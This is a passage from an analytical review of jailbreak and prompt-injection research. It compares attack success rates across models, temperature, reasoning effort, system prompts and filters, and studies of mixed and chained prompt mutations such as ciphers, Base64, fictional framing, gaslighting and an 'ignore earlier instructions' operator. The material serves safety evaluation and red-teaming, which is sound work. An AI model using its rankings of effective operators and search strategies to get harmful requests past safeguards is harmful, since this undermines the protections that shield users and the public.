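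They measured capability by the share of questions a model answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. With *a* as the attacker's score and *t* as the target's, the capability gap is

gap = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

The logit stretches scores near 0 and 1, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. The median curve across targets was

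logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

This formula gives the following predictions:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 71% |
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |

A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 targets also predicted attack success on Gemini and OpenAI reasoning models fairly well. But those models were all more capable than every attacker, so the comparison covers only the low end of the curve.

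Capability doesn't fully explain resistance. Three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B were much harder to break than their capability scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest this was due to unusually heavy safety training, since Llama 2 often refused harmless requests and Llama 3 8B seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models fit the general trend. More capable models also tend to be newer and may have had better safety training, so the trend doesn't prove that capability itself causes resistance.

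#### Random mutations and written ones

The capability gap applies to paraphrases and other rewrites that a model produces. A stronger attacker model should make these more effective, so an unchanged target can become easier to attack after its release. An attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro than with its scores in science and mathematics, possibly because persuasion draws on knowledge similar to social science.

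Random capitalization doesn't improve when a new model comes out. The formula doesn't apply to it, because an operator that shuffles letters has no test score. An attacker can make random mutations stronger only by adding operators or attempts, and the growth laws in the previous section apply to those additions. This limit may matter more as targets improve, since TAP did much better than random text changes in He and colleagues' 20-call test on GPT-5.

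### Current frontier models

The clearest size comparison among recent commercial models comes from a prompt injection contest. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to hide instructions in emails, code and web pages. To count as a success, an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the model's final reply. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the most capable model, Opus, resisted best, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding, compared with 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. Haiku ran with reasoning on and the other two with it off, so if reasoning helps models resist, the real gap between Haiku and the others is wider.

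Across all 13 models, capability correlated only weakly with the attack success rate (−0.31, *p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks on them succeeded 8.5% and 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect robustness more than its raw capability. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers a larger contest held that year, similarly reports that GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust.

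Newer models are not always safer either. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the current version of the Claude red-team study cited earlier, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models voted that it was.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 (newest) |
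|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst on both attacks it faced. But Franco used a newer attacker model against it, and the capability-gap study suggests this alone could raise the success rate. Persuasion succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, while TAP succeeded less than twice as often. Either Fable 5.1 is more vulnerable to persuasion or the new attacker is more persuasive, and running the old attacker on Fable 5.1 would show which.

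The fixed disguises look weaker than they are because their success rates are per attempt, with six disguises tried on each request, while TAP's rate is per request. But even if all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 had come from different requests, the disguises would have worked on only 1.0% of requests.

### Temperature

Lowering the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness in a model's replies, but the random text changes in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* still worked at that setting. Compared with temperature 1, the attack's success rate fell least for Claude 3 Opus, by 0.7 percentage points, and most for Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 27.7 points. Lowering the temperature had a similar effect on image attacks and a larger effect on speech attacks. The researchers suspect that the speech services filter out some of the changes to the sound, so the attack depends more on randomness in the reply.

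Temperature also affects whether a successful prompt works again. The researchers sent successful text variants another 100 times each. Averaged over six models, the variants worked 29% of the time at temperature 1 and 33% at temperature 0. (The paper gives averages of 32% and 47%, which don't match its figures for the individual models.) At temperature 0, most variants worked either nearly every time or almost never. An attacker can therefore reuse a good variant more reliably at temperature 0, but gains little by resending one that failed.

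These tests used models from 2024. Biroli's later experiments on a small open model also suggest that temperature has a partial effect, since it changed only the part of the model's resistance that varies between variants.

### Reasoning effort

Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they reply, and some services let the user choose how much reasoning the model does. In January 2025, OpenAI researchers tested whether more reasoning makes a model harder to attack. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025), they varied the reasoning effort of o1-preview and o1-mini without training either model against the attacks.

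More reasoning worked best when the rule was unambiguous. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker used that text to try to make the model give a particular wrong answer. As the model reasoned more, the attacks' success rate generally fell towards zero. The same happened when the attacker hid instructions in a web page. In a few cases, a little more reasoning first made the attack more effective, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern. Understanding has a similar effect in small models.

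For harmful requests, more reasoning improved resistance to a collection of 35 known jailbreaks, but it made little difference when another model rewrote the request up to 25 times using descriptions of the target's replies. The researchers attribute this to the test, because the attacker often removed the harmful intent and the grader still counted an informative reply as a successful attack. By this report's definition, many of those rewrites were different questions rather than mutations.

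People also tried to break o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried those prompts at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

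The highest level roughly doubled the work needed to find a successful prompt. Level 3 already provided most of the benefit against prompts from other levels.

#### Replies to the OpenAI study

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They forced each model to reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens. With longer reasoning, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Longer reasoning made almost no difference on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length. It probably helped more against injection because the prompts in that test told the model to ignore other instructions, which gave it a clear rule to apply, while harmful requests leave more room for judgement.

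Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning can make a model less robust if the attacker can read the reasoning. If each token has at least a small chance of revealing something harmful, the chance that some token does so grows with the length of the reasoning, much as ASR@N grows with the number of attempts. When they scored the reasoning instead of the reply, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning got longer. The practical danger varies. A model that mentions an injected instruction in its reasoning may still not follow it, but when the request itself is harmful, the reasoning could contain the answer.

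In OpenAI's tests with manipulated images, the highest reasoning effort only lowered the attack's success rate from 46% to 39%. To explain why reasoning helped so little, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that a model has to represent an input reasonably well before reasoning about it can help. In their experiments on image attacks, extra computation improved robustness much more in models that had already had adversarial training. Most of these attacks changed pixels using a model's gradients, so the results apply only indirectly to mutated text, but they suggest that reasoning would help more with a misspelled request than with one the model can hardly read.

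Evidence from newer models is limited. In the 2025 contest, turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, but longer reasoning barely helped o3-mini. Dziemian and colleagues reran about 2,400 successful injections on two versions of Kimi K2. The injections succeeded 30% of the time on the reasoning version and 35% on the non-reasoning version. Some of them had originally succeeded against the reasoning version, so the test may understate its advantage. The two versions may also differ in training.

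### System prompts and provider filters

A reminder in the system prompt can considerably reduce attack success, at least on small models. Niloy and Rahaman added an instruction to refuse harmful requests whatever their framing or encoding. Attack success fell by 40 percentage points on both models tested, to 10% for Mistral 7B and 5% for Llama 3.1 8B. They used only 20 prompts per model and didn't check whether the reminder also caused refusals of harmless requests. Their judge for this test matched refusal phrases with straight apostrophes but missed those with curly ones, especially in Llama's responses. Part of Llama's drop may therefore come from a change in how it worded its refusals.

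System prompts can also make comparisons between models misleading. Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the same safety-focused system prompt, which makes their comparison fairer, but their rates may not match those of the products people use. Whoever controls the system prompt can weaken a model too. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, success against Cygnet, a commercial model with several defences, reached 67% after the researchers adjusted the system prompt, which ordinary chat users usually can't do.

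Providers may also run filters that block prompts or replies. *Best-of-N* tested Gemini with its optional filter turned off, on the grounds that an attacker would turn it off too, so the results describe the model without that filter. A filter that users can't turn off would make the same model look more robust.

Franco's results show that blocked or missing replies can affect how models compare. During the TAP attack, Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of attempts and Fable 5 to only 56%. Among prompts that received a reply, TAP's success rates were almost equal, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Persuasion's success rates still differed, at 3.1% and 0.7%. An attempt with no reply fails whatever the cause, but testers who want to know whether the model or a filter stopped it have to record such attempts separately.

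## Does searching two channels beat searching one?

A search that can change both the wording and the characters of a prompt may do slightly better than one limited to either, but the evidence is weak. In the most direct test, on DeepSeek models, the mixed search led by one or two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Studies that change text and images together do find extra failures. But when one of these studies limited the total amount of change, changing both worked about as often as changing only the text.

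### The DeepSeek test

In April 2026, Ren and colleagues tested a tool called PromptFuzz-SC on DeepSeek, a family of Chinese language models. They ran their bandit search in three modes:

- **Meaning-level.** The search could swap synonyms from a list of 147 groups, change the tone, add an invented setting or reorder parts of the prompt.
- **Character-level.** It could insert spaces or invisible characters, replace letters with similar-looking digits, or encode text in Base64.
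- **Mixed.** It could use both sets, drawing meaning-level and character-level operators in a ratio of 60 to 40.

Each mode ran with 32 combinations of eight query budgets (25 to 200, in steps of 25), two temperatures and two reply-length limits. The main measure was success per query. The researchers also recorded how many queries a success took and how similar the mutated prompt was to the original. A rule-based judge rejected replies that contained refusal phrases, merely agreed to help or had fewer than 40 characters. It counted other replies as successes if they had substantive, relevant content.

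On average, 16.8% of queries succeeded in the meaning-level mode, 17.9% in the character-level mode and 18.9% in the mixed mode. The mixed mode therefore led the meaning-level mode by 2.1 percentage points and the character-level mode by 1.0. The paper describes these leads as gains of 12.5% and 5.6%, which are relative to the lower rates. The table shows success per query in each setting, averaged over the eight budgets.

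| Temperature | Reply limit | Meaning-level | Character-level | Mixed | Mixed search beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 256 | 15.2% | 24.8% | 24.2% | Meaning-level only |
| 0.3 | 512 | 18.1% | 17.7% | 20.2% | Both |
| 0.7 | 256 | 17.1% | 14.1% | 16.6% | Character-level only |
| 0.7 | 512 | 16.7% | 15.1% | 14.5% | Neither |

The mixed search beat the character-level search in two of the four settings and the meaning-level search in two, but it beat both in only one. Its higher average than the meaning-level search comes entirely from the first row. Without that row, the averages are 17.3% for meaning-level and 17.1% for mixed. Character operators alone did slightly better than the mixed search in the first row, so the gain probably came from having character operators available, not from combining them with changes of wording.

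The mixed search also needed slightly more queries to reach a success, averaging 36.5 against 34.1 for the meaning-level search and 34.8 for the character-level search. Its best single result was 37.5%, just above the character-level search's 37.0%. The character-level result came at a budget of only 25 queries, where one more success adds 4 percentage points.

### How much could be chance?

The eight budgets add up to 900 queries per setting, or 3,600 per mode. Suppose that every query has an independent 18% chance of success and that the published averages weight all 32 combinations equally. The standard error of one mode's average is then

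SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) × Σ(1/*n*)) / 32 = √(0.148 × 0.435) / 32 ≈ 0.8 points

Here *p* is 0.18 and *n* is the number of queries in each run. The standard error of the difference between two modes is √2 times that of a single mode, or about 1.1 points. Two equally good modes would therefore differ by up to 2.2 points in 95% of experiments. Both of the mixed search's leads are within that range.

The real range is probably wider because the queries were not independent. The search builds new prompts from successful ones, so one chance success can lead to a cluster of them. Each budget also covered the whole search, which started from 50 prompts. A run of 25 queries could try at most half of those, and its result could depend on which ones it tried. If clustering made four queries only as informative as one independent query, the range would double to 4.4 points.

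Another rough check is to treat the four settings as repeats of one experiment. The 95% confidence interval for the two-channel search's lead is then about −6 to +10 points over the meaning-level search and −2 to +4 points over the character-level search. Both intervals include zero, so the two-channel search may have no real lead, although four settings are too few for a precise estimate.

Ren and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals. They tested only one model family and don't name the version, so another team couldn't be sure of testing the same model.

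### What the judge and the similarity score miss

The 40-character rule catches very short replies but not long ones that fail to answer. Given a scrambled question about library hours, a model might reply, "That looks like encoded text. Would you like help decoding it?" This reply is long enough to pass and contains no refusal phrase. The judge is supposed to require relevant content too, but simple rules can't check that reliably.

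Such errors could be more common in one mode than another. If the mixed mode's false positive rate were only 2 points higher, that could explain most or all of its lead.

The similarity score has a different problem. The paper calls it "stealth" and defines it as

similarity = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer prompt

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of characters that appears in both prompts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The table applies the formula to three changed versions of "What time does the library close on Sunday?"

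| Changed prompt | Same question? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| What time does the library open on Sunday? | No | 0.93 |
| How late does the library stay open on Sunday? | Yes | 0.74 |
| The original with an invisible character between every two characters | Yes, and it looks identical | 0.51 |

The similarity score is higher for the wrong question than for a good paraphrase, and lowest for a change that no reader could see. The mixed search had the highest average similarity, at 0.859, compared with 0.793 for the meaning-level search and 0.831 for the character-level search. This suggests that its prompts kept more of their original characters, but not that they kept their meaning. Checking for meaning could change how the search modes rank, as it did for the mutations that Chen and Besenk compared.

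### Mixed and chained mutation

In *mixed mutation*, a search can use operators from more than one channel. In *chained mutation*, two or more operators act in order on the same prompt. A mixed search might succeed on one goal with a typo and on another with a paraphrase without using both on one prompt. A chain can use only one channel, for example by adding a typo and then random capitals.

The mixed mode in the DeepSeek test could use both sets of operators and combine them, since one search step could apply several operators and later steps could start from an already mutated prompt. The other two modes could also chain operators, but only within their own set. The results therefore can't show whether any benefit came from having more operators to choose from or from combining operators across sets.

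Ren and colleagues observed that successful mixed prompts contained about three meaning-level operators for every two character-level ones. They considered this consistent with the two kinds helping each other, though they did not treat it as proof. But the search drew its operators in the same 60-to-40 ratio, so successful prompts would show that ratio even if the mix of operators had no effect on success.

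### What a fair comparison needs

A larger pool of operators can help even if the channels don't interact. Suppose a character operator works 10% of the time on half the goals and never on the rest, and a wording operator works 10% of the time on the other half. Twenty attempts per goal with either operator alone would break 44% of the goals. Ten attempts with each would break 65%, even though no prompt used both. If the attacker kept going after each success, the success rate per query would be 5% in every case.

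A fair comparison should therefore include another baseline that splits the budget evenly between two single-channel searches and pools their results. In this example, the pooled searches would also break 65% of the goals. The combined search would have to break more goals than this baseline to show that searching both channels together helps.

The baseline for the mixed search's success per query is a weighted average of the rates for its two sets of operators. If the search on DeepSeek had used the two sets in a 60 to 40 ratio, with no interaction between them, its expected rate would be 0.6 × 16.8% + 0.4 × 17.9%, or 17.2%. The actual rate was higher, at 18.9%, but the difference could be due to chance or to the bandit learning to favour the more successful operators.

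The modes also need equal numbers of operators. A tester could compare eight wording operators, eight character operators, and a mix of four of each. Ideally, the tester would repeat this with different selections, since one strong operator could decide the result.

The budget should count queries rather than time. Moshood and colleagues ran their fuzzer five times from the same 97 prompts, for 20 minutes each time. Repeating the search shows how much its results vary, but a time limit would disadvantage slower operators. Chen and Besenk needed about 4.7 seconds to generate and check one mutant written by a language model, while a program can add a typo almost instantly.

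Detecting small differences also takes a lot of data. A tester would need about 23,000 independent queries per mode for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point at these success rates, but the DeepSeek budgets allowed 3,600.

### Text and images together

Most other recent comparisons involve models that read both text and images. In *Align is not Enough* (2025), an attack that optimised a text suffix and an image together succeeded more often than one that paired a GCG suffix with a separately made image. Both attacks changed two channels, so the result is evidence that coordinating the changes can help. But the researchers built their attack using a substitute model, so the result may not apply to random mutations under black-box access.

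*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its attack was weaker without the text changes, without the image changes, or without the step that optimised them together. This suggests that each part helped, but removing a channel also reduces the total amount of change, which could weaken the attack by itself. Zhou and colleagues found that fuzzing both channels raised GPT-5.2's rate of made-up content from 27.7% to 38.7%, but without text-only and image-only results, we can't tell whether two channels are better than one.

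#### Do the two changes interact?

In *VLTest*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) looked for failures that occur only when both the image and the text change. They tested eight models on ordinary tasks, such as answering questions about a picture, rather than on harmful requests. For each combination of changes, they compared four inputs: the original, the changed image alone, the changed text alone, and both changes together. They counted a failure only if the model got the first three right and a judge confirmed that the correct answer had stayed the same. They gave all methods equal budgets and ran those with random choices five times on the models they hosted themselves.

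Changing the image and text together exposed many new failures. On PaliGemma, an open model, 1,000 queries with changed images found about 79 failures, and 1,000 with changed text found about 74. Another 1,000 queries with both changed found 197 failures that neither change had caused alone. However, this comparison favors the combined search, which had already used 1,000 queries to identify single changes the model could handle.

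Combining changes also makes it harder to keep the question the same. In 8.3% of the apparent joint failures, each change on its own preserved the correct answer but the two together altered it.

Duan and colleagues then tested whether the changes interacted or their effects simply added up. They used the model's margin, which is how strongly it prefers the correct answer over the wrong one it eventually gives. If the effects add up, then

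predicted margin = margin with changed image + margin with changed text − original margin

Suppose the original margin is 3 and each change alone reduces it to 1. The predicted margin with both is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the model should fail even if the changes don't interact. If each change alone reduces the margin only to 2, the predicted margin is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. A failure in that case means the two changes together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

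Only 16.5% of the 84,768 failures with usable scores were interactions of this kind. In the other 83.5%, the separate effects were enough to explain the failure. In the typical failure, the combined effect was a little smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Two changes to the text might therefore have worked as well as one change to each channel, but Duan and colleagues did not test this.

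#### Limiting the total change

Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026), in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, come closer to a fair test of two channels. They asked four open models to draw boxes around named objects, and used an evolutionary search to look for changes to the image, the text or both that would make the models fail. Each change had a severity between 0 and 1, and the severities could total at most 1, so a search that used both channels had to divide this allowance between them.

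Across 16 combinations of model and scene type, changing both the text and the image had the best or joint-best result in 11, and changing only the text did best in the other five. But statistical tests that compared results on the same images showed almost no difference between the two approaches, and the only significant difference in success rate favoured text alone. Some combinations had too few images for a reliable test, and one seems to have had only six. In one of the largest combinations, Qwen3-VL on 95 images of single objects, the search succeeded on 92.6% of images when it changed both channels, 93.7% when it changed only the text and 6.3% when it changed only the image. When only misplaced boxes counted as model failures, the success rate was 52.6% with both channels and 43.2% with text alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

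Using both channels had a clearer effect on the size of the edits. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the search needed significantly smaller changes to the text when it could also change the image. Smaller changes could help an attacker avoid notice or a tester keep the meaning intact. Still, people judged the altered inputs clear enough to do the task in only 60% to 76% of assessments, depending on the model, so some of the failures may have come from inputs that people couldn't understand either.

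## What happens when two mutations are applied to the same prompt?

Applying two mutations to one prompt usually works no better than using the stronger one alone. In the largest test, 5% to 14% of pairs, depending on the model, worked better than either mutation alone, and no pair did so on all three models. Attackers who search for good combinations do much better, although some of their success comes from making many attempts.

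### Two baselines

Suppose one operator succeeds on a share *p* of goals and another on a share *q*. An evaluator can compare the chained prompt with two baselines. One is the better single operator, max(*p*, *q*). The other is the chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds, using each operator once:

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

The two mutations reinforce each other if the chain beats the baseline, interfere if it falls short, and have no combined effect if it matches.

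Whether combining two mutations makes an attack more effective can depend on the baseline. Suppose typos succeed on 30% of goals, translation on 20%, and both applied to the same prompt on 38%. The combined prompt beats either mutation alone, but trying each mutation in a separate prompt would succeed on 44% of goals (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) if the two attempts are independent. An attacker with only one attempt per goal would therefore do best with the combined prompt.

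Pharmacologists use the same baselines for pairs of drugs. *Combinations of Kinase Inhibitors Protecting Myoblasts against Hypoxia*, for example, measures drug synergy against both the "highest single agent" and the independence formula, which is known as Bliss independence. *Drug Combinations* gives a version that connects the two. If *p* is the higher rate,

expected rate = *p* + *q*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

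Here *r* is the correlation between susceptibility to one drug and susceptibility to the other. The formula gives the rate expected under independence when *r* = 0, and the rate for the better single drug when *r* = 1. In the example with typos and translation, *r* = 0.5 gives 37%, so the chain's 38% would count as slight reinforcement.

For prompts, *r* is probably above zero, because some requests are harder to break than others whatever the mutation. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* found moderate correlations in difficulty between text, image and audio versions of the same requests. The independence formula therefore probably overstates the chance that at least one of two separate attempts succeeds. An evaluator can avoid assuming independence by running each mutation separately on the same requests and counting the requests that at least one mutation breaks.

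Another problem is that a chain changes the prompt more than either operator does alone. *Analysis of drug combinations* illustrates this with two imaginary drugs with identical effects. A dose of 4 of either drug produces 25% of the effect, and a dose of 8 produces 91%. If 4 of each together produced 60%, the independence formula would indicate synergy, because it predicts only 44%. But the same total dose of either drug alone would have a larger effect. A fair test of two prompt mutations should likewise include each operator alone at double strength.

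#### An early example

In a 2023 experiment, Wei and colleagues combined Base64 encoding with two added instructions, one dictating how the reply must begin and the other banning common refusal phrases. They tested the combination on 32 harmful requests.

| Model | Single success rates | Two baselines | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22%, 25%, 34% | 34% and 61% | 56% |
| Claude v1.3 | 0%, 16%, 38% | 38% and 48% | 66% |

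On Claude, combining the two mutations succeeded on more requests than the better mutation alone, and on more than would be expected if the two worked independently. On GPT-4, the combination also beat the better mutation alone, but it fell less than two requests short of the number expected under independence. It failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, apparently because the prompts were too complex for it.

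In the same experiment, another pair of mutations reinforced each other more clearly. Encoding only the request succeeded 9% of the time on GPT-4, and asking only for an encoded reply succeeded 6% of the time. Doing both succeeded 34% of the time, compared with the 14% expected if the two acted independently. Wei and colleagues infer that the opening of the reply, as the model decodes it, helps determine whether the model refuses.

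### A test of 132 ordered pairs

In May 2026, Bugnot and colleagues published a test of all 132 ordered pairs of 12 different operators on 520 harmful requests. The targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model. Unlike the mixed search on DeepSeek described earlier, this test fixed the order of the operators in advance, so the target's replies did not affect it.

A language model applied each operator by following written instructions. An attempt succeeded if one classifier labelled the reply unsafe and another labelled it as fulfilling the original request. The table shows how often each operator succeeded when used alone.

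| Operator | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| False claims ("gaslighting") | 16.3% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Faulty reasoning ("cognitive hacking") | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| Claim of special privileges | 12.9% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Role-play | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Examples of compliance | 7.7% | 19.2% | 2.8% |
| Sentence for the model to complete | 6.7% | 15.5% | 1.7% |
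| Translation | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Cipher | 4.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Paraphrase | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Symbols and misspellings | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 11.9% | 14.8% | 7.0% |

Fictional framing raises the averages considerably; without it they would be 7.3%, 9.8% and 3.4%. Only translation, ciphers, paraphrase and character changes are meant to restate the request, so the other eight operators are mutations only in a loose sense.

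#### The two tests

A pair of mutations had to pass two tests. The first was persistence, meaning that both changes were still recognisable in the final prompt, as judged by a separate classifier for each operator. The researchers dropped every pair that kept both changes in fewer prompts than the median pair did. On DeepSeek, the median was 134 of the 520 prompts.

The second test was whether the chain had a higher success rate than either operator alone, which is the first and easier of the two baselines. On DeepSeek, a chain of gaslighting and cognitive hacking needed a success rate above 16.3% to pass, but it would have needed more than 28.4% to beat the rate expected if the two operators acted independently. Any pair that beats independence also beats the better single operator, so the share of pairs that reinforce each other in the stricter sense is at most the reported share and probably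 lower.

Only 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs (about 7 to 18) passed both tests. Which pairs passed depended on the model. Applying gaslighting, cognitive hacking or translation and then adding examples of compliance worked on DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4 Turbo.

Many pairs of mutations failed even when the prompt kept both changes. When a command to ignore earlier instructions was paired with translation, a cipher, paraphrase or character changes, an average of 338 prompts kept both changes, but only 0.76% of those succeeded. Translation alone had success rates of 4% to 24%. The added command may have made the request look more suspicious.

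Adding fictional framing after a weak operator raised success well above that of the weak operator alone, but the chain consistently did worse than fictional framing alone. Whether the chain counts as an improvement therefore depends on the baseline. The paper treats these chains inconsistently. One table marks gaslighting followed by fictional framing as a gain on all three models, apparently because it compares the chain only with gaslighting. The discussion gives fictional framing followed by gaslighting as an example of synergy, although according to the results section, chains starting with fictional framing generally did worse than fictional framing alone.

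### Why order matters

The second operator acts on the first one's output, so their order can change the result. If a model translates the library question into French and a program then scrambles the capitals, both changes survive. If the program scrambles the capitals first, the model will probably translate the question into French with ordinary capitalization, which removes the scrambling.

A character change can also prevent the second mutation from working. Moving every letter one place along the alphabet turns the library question into "Xibu ujnf epft uif mjcsbsz dmptf po Tvoebz?" A model asked to paraphrase this has no ordinary words to replace. It might return the text unchanged, so there is no paraphrase, or decode it before rewriting, which removes the cipher. The pair fails the persistence test in both cases.

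Bugnot and colleagues found that when a symbol or misspelling mutation was applied first, most pairs had no prompts in which both changes survived. When gaslighting was applied first, both changes survived in about 420 of the 520 prompts on average, because gaslighting adds a readable sentence that gives the next mutation plenty of text to change.

Some of these losses come from using a language model for every operator. A program can shuffle letters or switch capitals without understanding the text, so programmed character changes are easier to combine, but the order of changes still matters. *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) applied Base64 only after any word-level changes, since encoded text has no words to rearrange. The speech tests in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* also used a fixed order, because changing the pitch after adding music would change the pitch of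 the music too.

### How reliable is the result?

Each single operator's success rate covers all 520 requests, while a chain's covers only the prompts in which both changes survived. Suppose an operator succeeds on 10% of all requests but on 20% of those for which a chain survives. If the chain succeeds on 15% of that subset, it passes the test despite doing worse than the operator on the same requests. The mismatch could also hide a real gain.

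The persistence classifiers add further error. They were right 92% of the time on a hand-labelled sample, so both verdicts on a prompt would be right about 84% of the time if their errors were independent.

Bugnot and colleagues compared many pairs without testing for statistical significance. A 10% success rate on 134 prompts has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but a chain passed if it beat its stronger operator by any amount. If all of the roughly 66 pairs left after filtering had been exactly as good as their stronger operator, about half would have passed by chance. Far fewer did, so interference seems common, unless the selection of prompts lowered most of the chains' rates. Some of the pairs that passed may still have done so by chance.

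The share also depends on which pairs are counted. The paper's formula divides by all 132 pairs, including those the filter removed. Among the pairs that remained, about 10% to 28% passed.

The target models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers chose them because their safeguards were weak enough to let some simple attacks through. On a current model, most of these operators might succeed so rarely that 520 requests would be too few to distinguish interference from no effect. The study also didn't test chains of three or more operators, or apply any operator twice, which would have helped show whether a gain came from the particular pair or just from changing the prompt more.

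### Combinations chosen by a search

Results look very different when an attacker searches for combinations that work. *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) writes each attack as a short program made of text transformations. In each round, a language model was given 15 example programs and wrote 20 new ones. The search tested each new program on five harmful requests and added the programs that did better than average to the pool of examples. The best version used a bandit algorithm that favoured successful examples.

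They then tested the ten best programs for each of six target models on 50 requests. The highest success rates were 94% on GPT-4o, 90% on Llama 3 70B and 44% on Claude 3 Sonnet. These were 10 to 50 percentage points above the best earlier attack on each model. The Claude results aren't directly comparable with the others, because Anthropic noticed the experiments and added filters to the researchers' account. The automatic judge was also only 78% accurate on a sample of human-labelled replies.

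Even with the search, most programs were weak. Of 15,891 new programs, only 2,656, or one in six, reached an estimated success rate of 40%, which meant succeeding on two of the five requests. This helps reconcile h4rm3l with the ordered-pair study, since most combinations can be useless on a model even if a few are very effective. Bugnot and colleagues report what happens to every pair, while h4rm3l's highest rates are for the best of thousands of programs.

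Finding those few can take many queries. Each round of the h4rm3l search could use up to 100 queries, testing 20 programs on five requests each. The top 20 programs averaged over 80% success on GPT-4o after fewer than ten rounds, but reaching that level on Claude 3 Sonnet took more than 60 rounds, or roughly 6,000 queries. An attacker could then reuse a successful program on many requests, but the best programs for one model were rarely as effective on another, which matches the lack of transfer in the ordered-pair study.

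#### Does choosing the next operator well help?

A 2025 attack on GPT-4o provides a more direct test of selection. Qi, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *MAJIC*, responded to each failure by adding another disguise to the prompt. They used a table of how often disguise *j* succeeds after disguise *i* has failed:

*A*ᵢⱼ = successes of *j* after *i* failed / failures of *i*

They first filled in the table by attacking a smaller model, then updated their preferences while attacking the target. This method succeeded on 95.7% of requests, compared with 65.2% when the same disguises were applied in random order and 68.5% when the order was fixed.

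Choosing disguises well clearly helped, but this doesn't prove that particular disguises reinforce each other. A disguise that works well by itself would also score highly after most failures, so the table may simply have led the attack to pick strong disguises. All three versions of the attack could combine disguises, and none started afresh with a single disguise after each failure. The full attack succeeded on 12% of requests with one query. If every request had an independent 12% chance of success on each try, 40 tries would succeed on more than 99% of requests without combining disguises.

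Learned selection also raises attack success on newer models. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu et al., 2026) expanded the approach to a pool of 200 strategies, applying up to three in sequence and allowing 60 queries per request. The attack succeeded on 93.7% of requests to GPT-5.5 and 78.2% to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without learned selection, the rates fell to 84.5% and 65.0%. This study also did not compare chains with single strategies.

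Its comparison with other attacks is less reliable. It reports rates of 52.7%, 35.5% and 1.5% for TAP on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but *MAJIC* reported the same three rates for TAP on Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also far below the 43% that He and colleagues found with only 20 calls.

### Reinforcement or just more attempts?

Combining mutations can also help the attacker by providing a wider variety of prompts to try. Huang built random chains from 20 reversible text changes, including ciphers, reversed words and Base64. Each prompt included a step-by-step explanation of the encoding. With 25 random chains per request, the attack succeeded on 83.8% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 91.2% of those to Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024.

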